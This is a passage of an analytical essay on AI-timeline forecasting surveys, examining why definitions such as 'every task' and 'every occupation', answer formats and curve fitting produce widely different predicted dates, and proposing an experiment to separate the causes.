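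Because of this disagreement, the gap between two medians can be a poor guide to what any individual thinks. Suppose three experts date the Turing test to 2030, 2040 and 2060, and Nobel-quality science to 2045, 2060 and 2035 respectively. The medians, 2040 and 2045, are five years apart, but the first expert expects the science 15 years after the Turing test, the second 20 years after, and the third 25 years before. This problem is smaller for the 2018 thresholds, because no coherent respondent could put 99% before 90%.

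Some of the disagreement may have come from different understandings of "Turing test". When participants asked which Turing test they meant, the researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, which chatbots might game. AI Impacts notes that people use the term both for a test of ordinary conversation and for a much broader written test of human abilities. Someone with the broad version in mind has good reason to expect AI to pass it only after producing Nobel-quality science, since the examiner could ask for such work.

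The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 involved more people and milestones that were even harder to compare. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for accuracy and for useful arguments. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Another was when a single system would meet four criteria for "advanced AI". The system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

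After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey about AGI and TAI by 2070. They defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labor or bring about a comparably profound transformation. They defined TAI as any scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. The medians below come from Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Institute.

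| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Advanced AI, 50% year | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up) | 13% | 25% |
| TAI by 2070 (follow-up) | 3.8% | 16% |
| A year of growth above 15% by 2100 (follow-up) | 3% | 10% |

Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers puts the 50% year for Bostrom's affirmation at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts, which is 17 and 10 years later than the same groups' dates for advanced AI. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the definitions, because the organisers asked for probabilities for Bostrom's affirmation and dates for advanced AI, and the two formats are known to give different results. Only some of the participants answered each question, around 30 superforecasters and at most 24 experts.

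The lower probabilities for AGI in the follow-up are more surprising. The superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question and later took the follow-up survey had given a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. In the follow-up, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, even though that deadline was twenty years later. For experts, the figure fell from 45.5% to 25%. AI news probably doesn't explain the fall, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, early in the follow-up period, and that should have raised the probabilities if it had any effect.

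However, more people answered the follow-up than the original question, so a change of respondents might explain the lower AGI figures. The question about economic growth provides a check, because the organisers worded it the same way both times. The superforecasters' answer hardly changed (2.75% in the tournament and 3% afterwards), which suggests that their lower figure for AGI reflects the stricter definition. The experts' answer dropped from 16.9% to 10%, so part of their fall on AGI probably has nothing to do with the definition.

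The AGI and TAI questions in the follow-up are the best-matched pair in the tournament because they share a format, a year and almost all their respondents. Superforecasters thought TAI less than a third as likely as AGI, while experts thought it about two-thirds as likely. Both groups evidently believed that AI could do all human work without making the economy grow by 15% in a year, but superforecasters believed this much more strongly.

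These answers are inconsistent, though. The organisers define TAI as a year of growth above 15%, so the probability of such growth by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability of TAI by 2070. It is lower in both groups, at 3% against 3.8% for superforecasters and 10% against 16% for experts. The numbers of respondents match, so presumably the same people answered both questions and some contradicted themselves. Perhaps they pictured powerful machines when they read "transformative AI" and thought of economic history when asked only about growth. If experts' answers can differ by six percentage points between two descriptions of practically the same event, the nine-point gap between AGI and TAI is weak evidence about the definitions.

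Hadshar and the Institute also derived a figure for TAI in another sense, using Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. With some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts as inputs, it gives about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times the superforecasters' direct answer. The difference in definitions is not the only possible reason for the gap. The model estimates when the computing power will be affordable, not when the impact will occur, and the calculation kept Cotra's estimate of how much computing is necessary, which superforecasters may not share.

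### Gaps that shrink as the dates approach

Each survey so far recorded forecasts at a single point in time. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has had questions open on two AGI milestones for years, so we can track how the gap between their forecast dates changes. Its users are not a sample of experts, and they choose which questions to answer, so the people forecasting the two milestones are only partly the same.

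The easier question is about the first "weakly general AI". A single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to identify the machine. The system also has to assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many fields and solve interview-level programming problems. This milestone is harder overall, but a system could reach it without reaching the easier one because it doesn't require the Atari game.

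At the end of October 2022, according to Hadshar, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weaker milestone and 2040 for the stronger one. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed 23 August 2028 and October 2032, from about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. The weaker milestone's date hardly changed, but the stronger one's moved about eight years earlier, so the gap between the same two milestones shrank from twelve years to four.

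In both 2022 and 2026, however, Metaculus forecasters expected the stronger milestone to take about three times as long as the weaker one. In 2022 they put the weaker milestone roughly six years away and the stronger one eighteen. In 2026 they put them about two and six years away.

The newest forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that combines a model with its members' judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's 50% date is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030, all assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible. A later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually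 all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates for both milestones forward by about a year and a half. The gap between the milestones therefore stayed about the same, unlike on Metaculus, but these are the views of two people over a few months.

### How large the effect is

The table compares the pairs that have dates. "Years away" counts from the year of the survey, except for Metaculus in 2026, where it counts from the date of the forecast. The tournament figures use the rough 50% years worked out above.

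| Study | Easier or earlier milestone | Harder or later milestone | Years away | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 10 and 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks | 25 and 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 90%, all systems together | 90%, one system | 25 and 32.5 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
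| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Third-grade pupil | Nobel-quality science | 21 and 36 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Hadshar, superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | Bostrom affirms AGI | 38 and 55 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Hadshar, experts, 2022 | Advanced AI | Bostrom affirms AGI | 24 and 34 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Weakly general AI | General AI | 6 and 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | General AI | 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 |

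When the same people, or nearly the same, are given a different definition, the date typically moves by between several years and about 25 years. The largest difference within one survey is 40 years, between the dates for half of all tasks and for 99% of them. That is about twice the 21-year spread among the five headline years from Müller and Bostrom to LEAP, so definitions alone could explain a spread that large, though those surveys also differed in other ways.

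The gap in years between two milestones varies between groups of respondents, so it can't simply be carried from one survey to another. In the tournament, superforecasters put 17 years between the same two milestones and experts put 10, but both groups placed the harder milestone about 1.4 times as far away as the easier one. The 2018 survey offers similar evidence. Its regression, which controls for region, gender and type of job, implies that HLAI attendees expected AI to manage 90% or 99% of tasks in roughly half the time that other respondents did. For half of all tasks, they expected it to take about two-thirds of the time, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. People who expect AI sooner also seem to expect shorter gaps between later milestones. Respondents in 2018 put 25 years between 90% and 99% of tasks, but adding 25 years to a date forecast in 2026 would therefore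 probably be too much.

On this evidence, ratios between waiting times hold across surveys better than differences in years do, but they still depend on which two milestones are compared. In the 2018 survey, requiring one system to do everything multiplies the waiting time by 1.3, while raising the share of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 2.5. No respondents in these studies were asked about both ESPAI's HLMI and LEAP's AGI, so there is no measured ratio between the two definitions behind the most recent expert dates.

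## Automating all tasks compared with automating all occupations

In all four waves of ESPAI, the 50% year for automating every occupation is more than half a century later than the 50% year for automating every task (HLMI). Respondents to the 2018 survey placed two milestones 25 years apart, but those milestones plainly differed in difficulty. ESPAI's two milestones are nearly the same, and if either is harder, it is HLMI, which has the earlier date.

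| Wave | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap in years | Years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 45 and 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 and 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

Some sources give slightly different years for the same waves, but these differences are tiny compared with the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In 2016 the aggregate curve for FAOL reached 50% after 122 years, but Grace and colleagues rounded this to 120 in their abstract, which is probably why *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2136 instead of 2138. AI Impacts first published the 2022 year for HLMI as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after what the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* describes as small changes to the code and the data cleaning. Portfolio.hu, the source for the 2024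 row, still uses 2059. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and lists 2110 for FAOL under the original method, compared with the published 2116.

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI years has nearly halved since 2022, but the ratio of the FAOL waiting time to the HLMI waiting time has risen from 2.7 to about four. The FAOL year is also much less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in little more than a year, while the HLMI year moved by one year and then by 13 over the same periods.

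### What each group read

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI (all tasks) and 774 about FAOL (all occupations). Nobody dated both, so no individual respondent put all occupations decades after all tasks. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey* (2024) discusses the 2023 survey under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions", but this contradiction is between two groups of people. Because the groups were assigned at random, the cause must be something in the questions.

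The questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, respondents in the HLMI group read the definition, then an instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then give their dates. They answer this question in the first of seven parts, before they see any of the survey's narrower tasks in the fifth.

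The FAOL group takes a longer route:

1. Respondents read what it means for an occupation to be fully automatable.
2. They say when this will be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.
3. They name an existing occupation that they think will be "among the final ones to be fully automatable", and date that too.
4. They read the definition of full automation of labor and date it.

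Respondents get no instruction about disruption in this sequence. Both groups are told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the FAOL group gets a second reminder when it names its last occupation. The final questions are also worded differently. HLMI respondents give the probability of "HLMI existing", while FAOL respondents in the fixed-years format say how likely it is that full automation "will happen".

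### The gap before any curve fitting

A date like 2116 depends on the curve that the analysts fit to each person's answers, so the gap could in principle come from the fitting. Adamczewski published the answers as respondents typed them, and the gap is already there. These are the medians for 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
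| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The last row is the most striking, because FAOL has ten more years to arrive and still gets a fifth of the probability.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. People who answered in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, so the later parts of their curves are extrapolated. The median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance within those 50 years. Adamczewski's figures for the original method put the 80% year for FAOL at 2843, which is not a credible forecast. He also found that opinion on FAOL is polarised, with one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% on the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100. An average of two such clusters can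 cross 50% at a date that few people would choose, and a modest change in the size of either cluster can move that date by decades. This may be why the FAOL year varies so much.

### Why the order is puzzling

The order is puzzling because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so achieving HLMI should also achieve FAOL. AI Impacts seems to have thought of the two questions as two ways to estimate the same quantity. Grace and colleagues list the question about occupations as one of three ways of eliciting predictions about HLMI, and the questionnaire's internal title for the FAOL block is "HLMI via jobs". The definition of FAOL even refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines could be built to carry out.

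HLMI may not entail FAOL, because a job may be more than its tasks. A head nurse gives injections and fills in charts, but also notices what needs doing next and is responsible for the result. If these also count as tasks, "every task" includes them and HLMI still entails FAOL. But a respondent who thinks of a task as something with a clear beginning and end may not count them. The preprint describes the relationship between tasks and occupations as "debatable".

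Researchers were randomly assigned to answer questions about either HLMI or FAOL. If they all thought HLMI no likelier than FAOL by any given year, as the entailment requires, the average probability for HLMI could exceed the average for FAOL only by chance. In 2023, the averages for a date 20 years ahead were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, a difference of 22 points. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so, leaving sampling error aside, at least 22% of researchers would have given HLMI the higher probability if they had answered each set of questions separately. The true share is probably much larger, since few people would give FAOL 0% and HLMI 100%. Those researchers need not be irrational, because they may understand the questions differently or assume different conditions. Most of the proposed explanations involve one of these differences.

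The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors* mentions three possible causes: the disruption instruction, the preceding questions, and respondents seeing tasks and occupations as less closely connected. The preprint adds two suggestions based on the team's experience testing the questions: respondents may take FAOL to require adoption, or may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

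### Adoption instead of ability

If respondents ignore the instruction and give the year when machines actually do all the work, FAOL should come later than HLMI by the time they expect adoption to take. The raw medians fit this reasonably well. FAOL is 35 years later than HLMI at the 10% level and 50 years later at the 50% and 90% levels, which looks like a roughly constant delay. "Full automation of labor" also sounds like a state of the economy, and the wording "will happen" is consistent with that reading.

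Fifty years is a long delay, though. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. But this is one writer's guess about knowledge work, and the adoption reading of FAOL is far more demanding. It requires that no human workers remain in any occupation, which could easily take much longer than fifty years after machines became able to do the work.

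A better test of whether slow adoption explains the gap is the date for a single occupation that should adopt AI quickly. In 2016, the 50% point for automating AI researchers was 80 years away among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. For machines beating people at every task, the whole sample's 50% point was 45 years away. So a large part of the gap already appears when the question is about one occupation. AI companies would hardly wait decades to use a machine that did their own research better and more cheaply, so adoption can't explain this part of the gap unless respondents thought they would.

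The forecasts for truck drivers were 10 to 13 years, depending on region, which leaves little room for a long period in which driverless trucks exist but companies don't buy them. This also suggests that slow adoption is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, although some respondents probably did have adoption in mind.

### The instruction about disruption

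Only HLMI respondents were told to ignore the possibility of a major disruption to science. If FAOL respondents took war, economic collapse or a ban on AI research into account, their dates should be later. This explanation is appealing because it would make both groups' answers coherent, with HLMI respondents giving a forecast conditional on no such disruption and FAOL respondents giving an unconditional one.

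The raw answers allow a check on how much disruption it would take. Because HLMI entails FAOL, a coherent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(no disruption by year t) × P(HLMI by year t, given no disruption)

In 2023 the average probability within ten years was 18.3% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 6.0% for full automation of labor (FAOL). Dividing the second by the first gives a maximum chance of no disruption of about 33%, so respondents would have had to see at least about a 67% chance of a major disruption to science before the end of 2033. The same calculation for 20 years requires at least a 65% chance.

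This calculation treats expectations of disruption and expectations of HLMI as unrelated. If the people who expect HLMI soonest also expect the most disruption, a somewhat lower chance of disruption would be enough to explain the 22-point gap. But there is little sign that respondents think disruption is anywhere near that likely. According to Portfolio.hu, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance to future AI causing human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The chance of any major disruption must be higher, since that figure covers only one kind of disaster, but it would have to be far higher to explain the gap. If respondents thought there was a 10% chance of disruption within 20 years, leaving out the instruction would lower the average for HLMI from 34.7% to about 31%, which accounts for between three and four of the 22 points.

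### What respondents count as a task

Perhaps the HLMI group reads "every task" as every task of a certain kind. This explanation has two versions, and the evidence for them differs.

On one version, "task" suggests mental work and "occupation" suggests the whole job, including the parts that need hands. FAOL would then be late because respondents expect robots to be late. If so, the occupations that they name as the last to be automated should be largely manual ones. The preprint sorts these answers into O\*NET's job families:

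| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Construction and repair are absent from the top five. Healthcare includes surgeons and dentists, and sport is physical, but most of the answers are about research, computing and management. The respondents' own line of work is at the top of the list, perhaps because of vanity or because they had just answered a question about AI researchers. Still, if they had thought robotics was the obstacle, they would surely have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing. The 2016 forecasts are consistent with this, since they put the automation of surgeons, whose work is both skilled and manual, 31 to 46 years away, much sooner than that of AI researchers.

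On the other version, "task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" includes the open-ended parts of a job, such as deciding which problem to work on. This fits the list much better, because research and management consist largely of such decisions. It also fits the late date for AI researchers. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years. Someone can believe that and still expect it to take far longer to replace the researcher, who has to choose topics for a whole career. The 2023 forecast isn't directly comparable with the 2016 dates for AI researchers, because the surveys are seven years apart and the forecast for AI researchers has moved earlier since 2016.

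ESPAI's third way of estimating when HLMI will arrive provides a little more support. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come, since they started working in it, towards human-level abilities "at the tasks studied in this area". Extrapolating from their answers puts the median area at human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the direct question about all tasks, and far from the 93 years from the one about all occupations. The agreement between the two task-based estimates could be a coincidence, though, because the third method doesn't ask respondents for a date and covers only one research area per person. Reaching human level in one area should be easier than reaching it in everything at once.

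### Calling the hard cases to mind

Respondents in the full automation of labor (FAOL) group spend several minutes thinking about particular jobs, including the one they consider hardest to automate, before they reach the FAOL question. Respondents in the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) group are not asked to think of any examples first. A well-known theory in psychology predicts that this difference affects their answers.

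In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

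Breaking a description of an event into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to make people judge the event more likely, because it reminds them of possibilities they would have overlooked. For example, people give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

If a milestone requires *all* occupations, the alternative is that machines still cannot do at least one of them, and there are many candidates, such as surgeon, AI researcher or judge. Suppose the milestone and the vague thought "something will be left over" each have a support of 1, so the judged probability of the milestone is 50%. If thinking through particular jobs raises the support for the alternative to 3, the probability falls to 25%, though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. If the probability is lower for every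 year, it reaches 50% in a later year.

Strictly, support theory is about how the event itself is described, and ESPAI puts the examples in earlier questions rather than in the definition of FAOL. Applying the theory to ESPAI is still a natural extension, because the theory explains the effect of unpacking partly by what comes to mind.

This explanation fits the case of AI researchers well. HLMI respondents answer for "every task" without considering AI research, which they would have dated much later if asked. Similarly, among the narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, three years later than HLMI. This order is possible, because a machine could beat every human worker at mathematics without solving a problem that none of them has solved. Still, it suggests that people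 who date "every task" aren't thinking of the hardest ones.

The preceding questions could also affect answers in a simpler way. A respondent who has entered "70 years" for the last occupation can't coherently enter less for all occupations, and so may give a later date than they would have without the earlier question. Some FAOL respondents evidently didn't check for coherence, because in 2016 the curves for those who had studied in Asia reached 50% after 109 years for AI researchers and after 104 for all occupations, although the curve fitting may have caused a reversal that small.

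On balance, the narrow reading of "task" and the hard cases that the FAOL questions bring to mind account for more of the data than the other explanations. The two are hard to tell apart because both predict that HLMI respondents leave out the work that is hardest to automate. They differ on whether respondents take "task" to exclude that work or simply don't think of it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

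ESPAI's design can't settle this because the two blocks differ in several ways at once. A split-ballot experiment could vary the elements that differ independently, pairing each version of one element with each version of the others.

| What varies | Versions | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Every task; every task, with a note that whole jobs and manual work count; every occupation | The note moves "every task" most of the way to "every occupation" |
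| Preceding questions | None; name the hardest case; date four examples and the hardest case | Dates get later for tasks and occupations alike |
| Disruption | With the instruction; without it | Dates without the instruction are much later |
| Adoption | Current wording; a separate question about adoption first | The separate question makes dates for occupations earlier |

The examples should have the same content in both forms. Where the occupation version lists surgeons and AI researchers, the task version should list operating on patients and doing AI research. Asking some respondents to name the hardest case without dating it would distinguish the effect of unpacking from that of anchoring on a number already on the screen. If naming the case is enough to produce late dates, the number isn't necessary. All respondents should see the same neutral label and be asked about the same years,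 such as 10, 20, 50 and 100 years from now, whereas ESPAI used 40 years for one group and 50 for the other.

These versions make 36 combinations. If 2,488 people responded, as many as answered the two questions in 2023, each combination would have only about 69. The comparisons would have larger groups because they pool people across combinations. Testing the disruption instruction would compare 1,244 people with another 1,244, and each of the three definitions would have about 829. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a guess based on the spread in 2023, the standard error of a comparison between two definitions is about 1.7 points. An effect of five points would be easy to detect, and the gap to be explained is 22 points. More people would be needed to learn how effects combine, for instance whether naming the hardest case matters more for occupations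 than for tasks.

At the end of the survey, each respondent should also answer using the other definition, then have the chance to revise both answers. If most respondents move their two dates together, they consider the milestones equivalent, and the original gap came from how they first thought about them. If most keep the dates apart and can explain why, the gap reflects a real opinion about jobs.

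Some of this is possible without a new survey. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from 2023, and every FAOL respondent was supposed to give a date for an occupation they expected to be automated last, just before giving one for all occupations. If most people gave the same date twice, FAOL is in effect a question about the hardest job they could think of. The questionnaire also has a box for comments on how respondents interpreted the questions, and the obvious use for those comments is to find people who had adoption in mind.

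### Whether to report the HLMI year alone

Adamczewski found evidence that writers report the HLMI results far more widely than the FAOL results. VentureBeat based its headline about AI beating humans at all tasks on HLMI and mentioned FAOL only in the body of the article. Both papers give the later FAOL date alongside the HLMI date in their abstracts, and AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 wave that the two questions "got very different answers". Adamczewski complains that the survey team left room for selective interpretation by not offering a single headline result. He proposes pooling the answers, which gives a 50% year of 2073.

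There is a reasonable case for quoting HLMI alone. Grace and colleagues designed its definition to capture what people mean by "human-level AI", so it suits readers who want to know about that. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question in 2023. The HLMI result also depends less on extrapolation, since the median respondent reached a 50% probability within the period the survey asked about. And if FAOL respondents were thinking partly of adoption, their date is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

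Those who want both dates reported can reply that the occupation question was meant to measure the same thing as the task question. Nobody knows which measurement is wrong, so it is hard to justify dropping one after seeing that they disagree. The choice also affects what readers conclude, since someone aged thirty in 2023 could expect to be alive in 2047, the HLMI date, but not in 2116, the FAOL date. If unpacking is the main cause of the gap, the HLMI date may be too early because respondents hadn't considered the hard cases. The FAOL date could still be wrong, since thinking about a list of obstacles can also lead people to exaggerate them.

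The second case is stronger, because the reasons for preferring HLMI justify putting it first but not leaving out a result that differs by 56 years in the latest wave. The years also convey the disagreement poorly, because the later one depends so heavily on extrapolation. It would be more informative to report the 2023 fixed-years answers, in which researchers gave machines, on average, a 35% chance of being able to do every task and a 12% chance of being able to do every occupation within 20 years.

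## From individual answers to one headline year

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI, 2047, in three steps. It asked each respondent for three points on a curve of probability against time, fitted a smooth curve to those points, and averaged the curves of 1,714 people. Other reasonable choices at these steps would have produced a different year from the same respondents. The format of the question alone can double the forecast number of years until HLMI.

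### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire uses both formats for the HLMI question. Respondents give either the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI or the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2016 the survey team meant to write 50 years, as in the questions about occupations, but typed 40 by mistake. AI Impacts kept the 40 so that later waves would match the first.

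Respondents who give probabilities put HLMI much later than respondents who give years. The table shows how many years after each survey the aggregate curve reaches 50%. The 2022 figures come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), and the 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Wave | Fixed-probabilities (respondents give years) | Fixed-years (respondents give probabilities) | Both formats combined |
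|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 46 | 37 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 24 |

The two formats gave estimates 17 years apart in both waves. The estimated wait for HLMI fell by 12 years between waves in both formats, so the choice of format greatly affects the estimated date but hardly affects the estimate of how far opinion moved.

For 2016, the raw answers give the clearest evidence that question format matters. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent who gave years expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years, while the median respondent who gave a probability for 40 years said 30%. A regression by Grace and colleagues, which controls for region, gender, seniority and citations, implies that the fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents give years, shortens a person's expected wait by about 29%, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 49%. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio's *Nem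 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives only the combined year.

The 2016 answers about occupations suggest that the effect grows with distance. These are medians:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within stated periods |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
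| HLMI | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% within 50 years |

The two formats give the same result for truck drivers at ten years. For AI researchers, one group gives automation within 50 years a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%. AI Impacts writes that the fixed-years format "universally" produces later dates, which is true of the table as a whole but not of the ten-year figure for truck drivers.

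The format also matters for comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the closest match to their result in the 2016 ESPAI is the median answer from the fixed-probabilities group. AI Impacts gives that median as 2057, which explains the 2057 that Grace and colleagues compare with Walsh's figures. The aggregate year of 2061 also includes answers from the people who gave probabilities.

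### Why inverse questions get different answers

Psychologists have found similar discrepancies in experiments with questions unrelated to AI. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer to a factual question. When asked instead how likely such a range was to contain the answer, people often said 50% or less. People also gave ranges of similar width when asked for a different level of confidence. They seem to choose a range that looks informative and pay little attention to the percentage.

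The two question formats in the 2023 ESPAI also gave different results. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance, so HLMI should have an 80% chance of arriving between 5 and 50 years out. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40, which implies a chance of perhaps 50% to 55% for the same period.

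Overconfidence of this kind can't be the whole explanation, though. If people who give years only made their ranges too narrow, their 90% year would be too early and their 10% year too late. Instead, their whole curve is earlier, including the 10% year, which is at 5 years compared with the 10 implied by the other format.

One possible reason is that people in both groups tend to write small numbers, which would make the dates earlier in the group asked for years and later in the group asked for probabilities. People who see 10, 20 and 40 years listed may also take this as the range in which opinions normally differ, and might answer differently if the list were 5, 10 and 20. ESPAI doesn't vary the listed years, so it can't test this.

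### A 750,000-fold difference

Answer format had a much larger effect on forecasts of human extinction in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its 2022 tournament. Members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the Institute instead asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

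*Thousands of AI Authors* cites the study as an extreme example of why even the average answer may be a poor guide to the truth. It describes the participants as college graduates and suggests that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them less susceptible. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a LEAP question and uses the same figures to argue that wording can distort any survey. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that the post conflates question wording with the special difficulty of measuring very low probabilities.

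The reply is reasonable for HLMI. People who think in whole percentages can't easily express one in a million, but HLMI probabilities are rarely that low. For HLMI within 20 years, the 2023 medians were 50% in one format and 30% in the other, so the odds were 2.3 times higher in the first. The Institute also changed both the scale and the examples, so its result doesn't show how much the scale alone matters.

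However, some timeline answers are very low. In 2016, the median chance of FAOL within 20 years was 0.01%, a thousandth of the 10% for HLMI. Few people have opinions precise enough to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% or 1%, so this thousandfold ratio probably exaggerates the difference in what the respondents believed.

### Why nobody knows which format is more accurate

The earlier research that Grace and colleagues cite didn't settle which format gives better forecasts. The forecasts can't yet be checked against the outcome, because HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, hasn't arrived. Even its arrival would be weak evidence, since HLMI in 2045 would be compatible with both a 50% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2057.

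ESPAI's narrower tasks offer a better test. In 2016, respondents forecast 32 of them, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. The ten-year period in the fixed-years questions ended in mid-2026, and the fitted curves give a ten-year probability for the fixed-probabilities questions too, so someone could now score both formats against what happened. The scorer would have to decide whether one of the best-resourced labs could have achieved each task in under a year, which is sometimes debatable.

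A larger problem is that the 32 outcomes aren't independent. If AI progressed faster than researchers expected in that decade, the format with earlier dates would do better on nearly every task, and if progress was slower, it would do worse. The result could also be misleading for HLMI, because the test covers only ten years and the formats differ most for distant milestones.

AI Impacts therefore gives the two formats equal weight. This is sensible if the truth is as likely to be near one format's answers as the other's, which is an assumption. The resulting 24-year wait behind the 2047 headline matches neither group of respondents, since one group's curve reached 50% after 17 years and the other's after 34.

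### Turning three answers into a curve

AI Impacts cleans the answers before fitting anything. Some respondents to the 2023 survey typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. It deleted answers in which the probability that HLMI had arrived fell over time, an error that 196 people made at least once. If someone wrote "never" or "infinity", the team entered 100,000,000 years. *Thousands of AI Authors* notes that the choice of number didn't affect the results.

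Each remaining set of answers consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts need a full curve because the two formats give different kinds of points, and because ten years from 2016 and ten years from 2023 are different calendar years. They use the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years as

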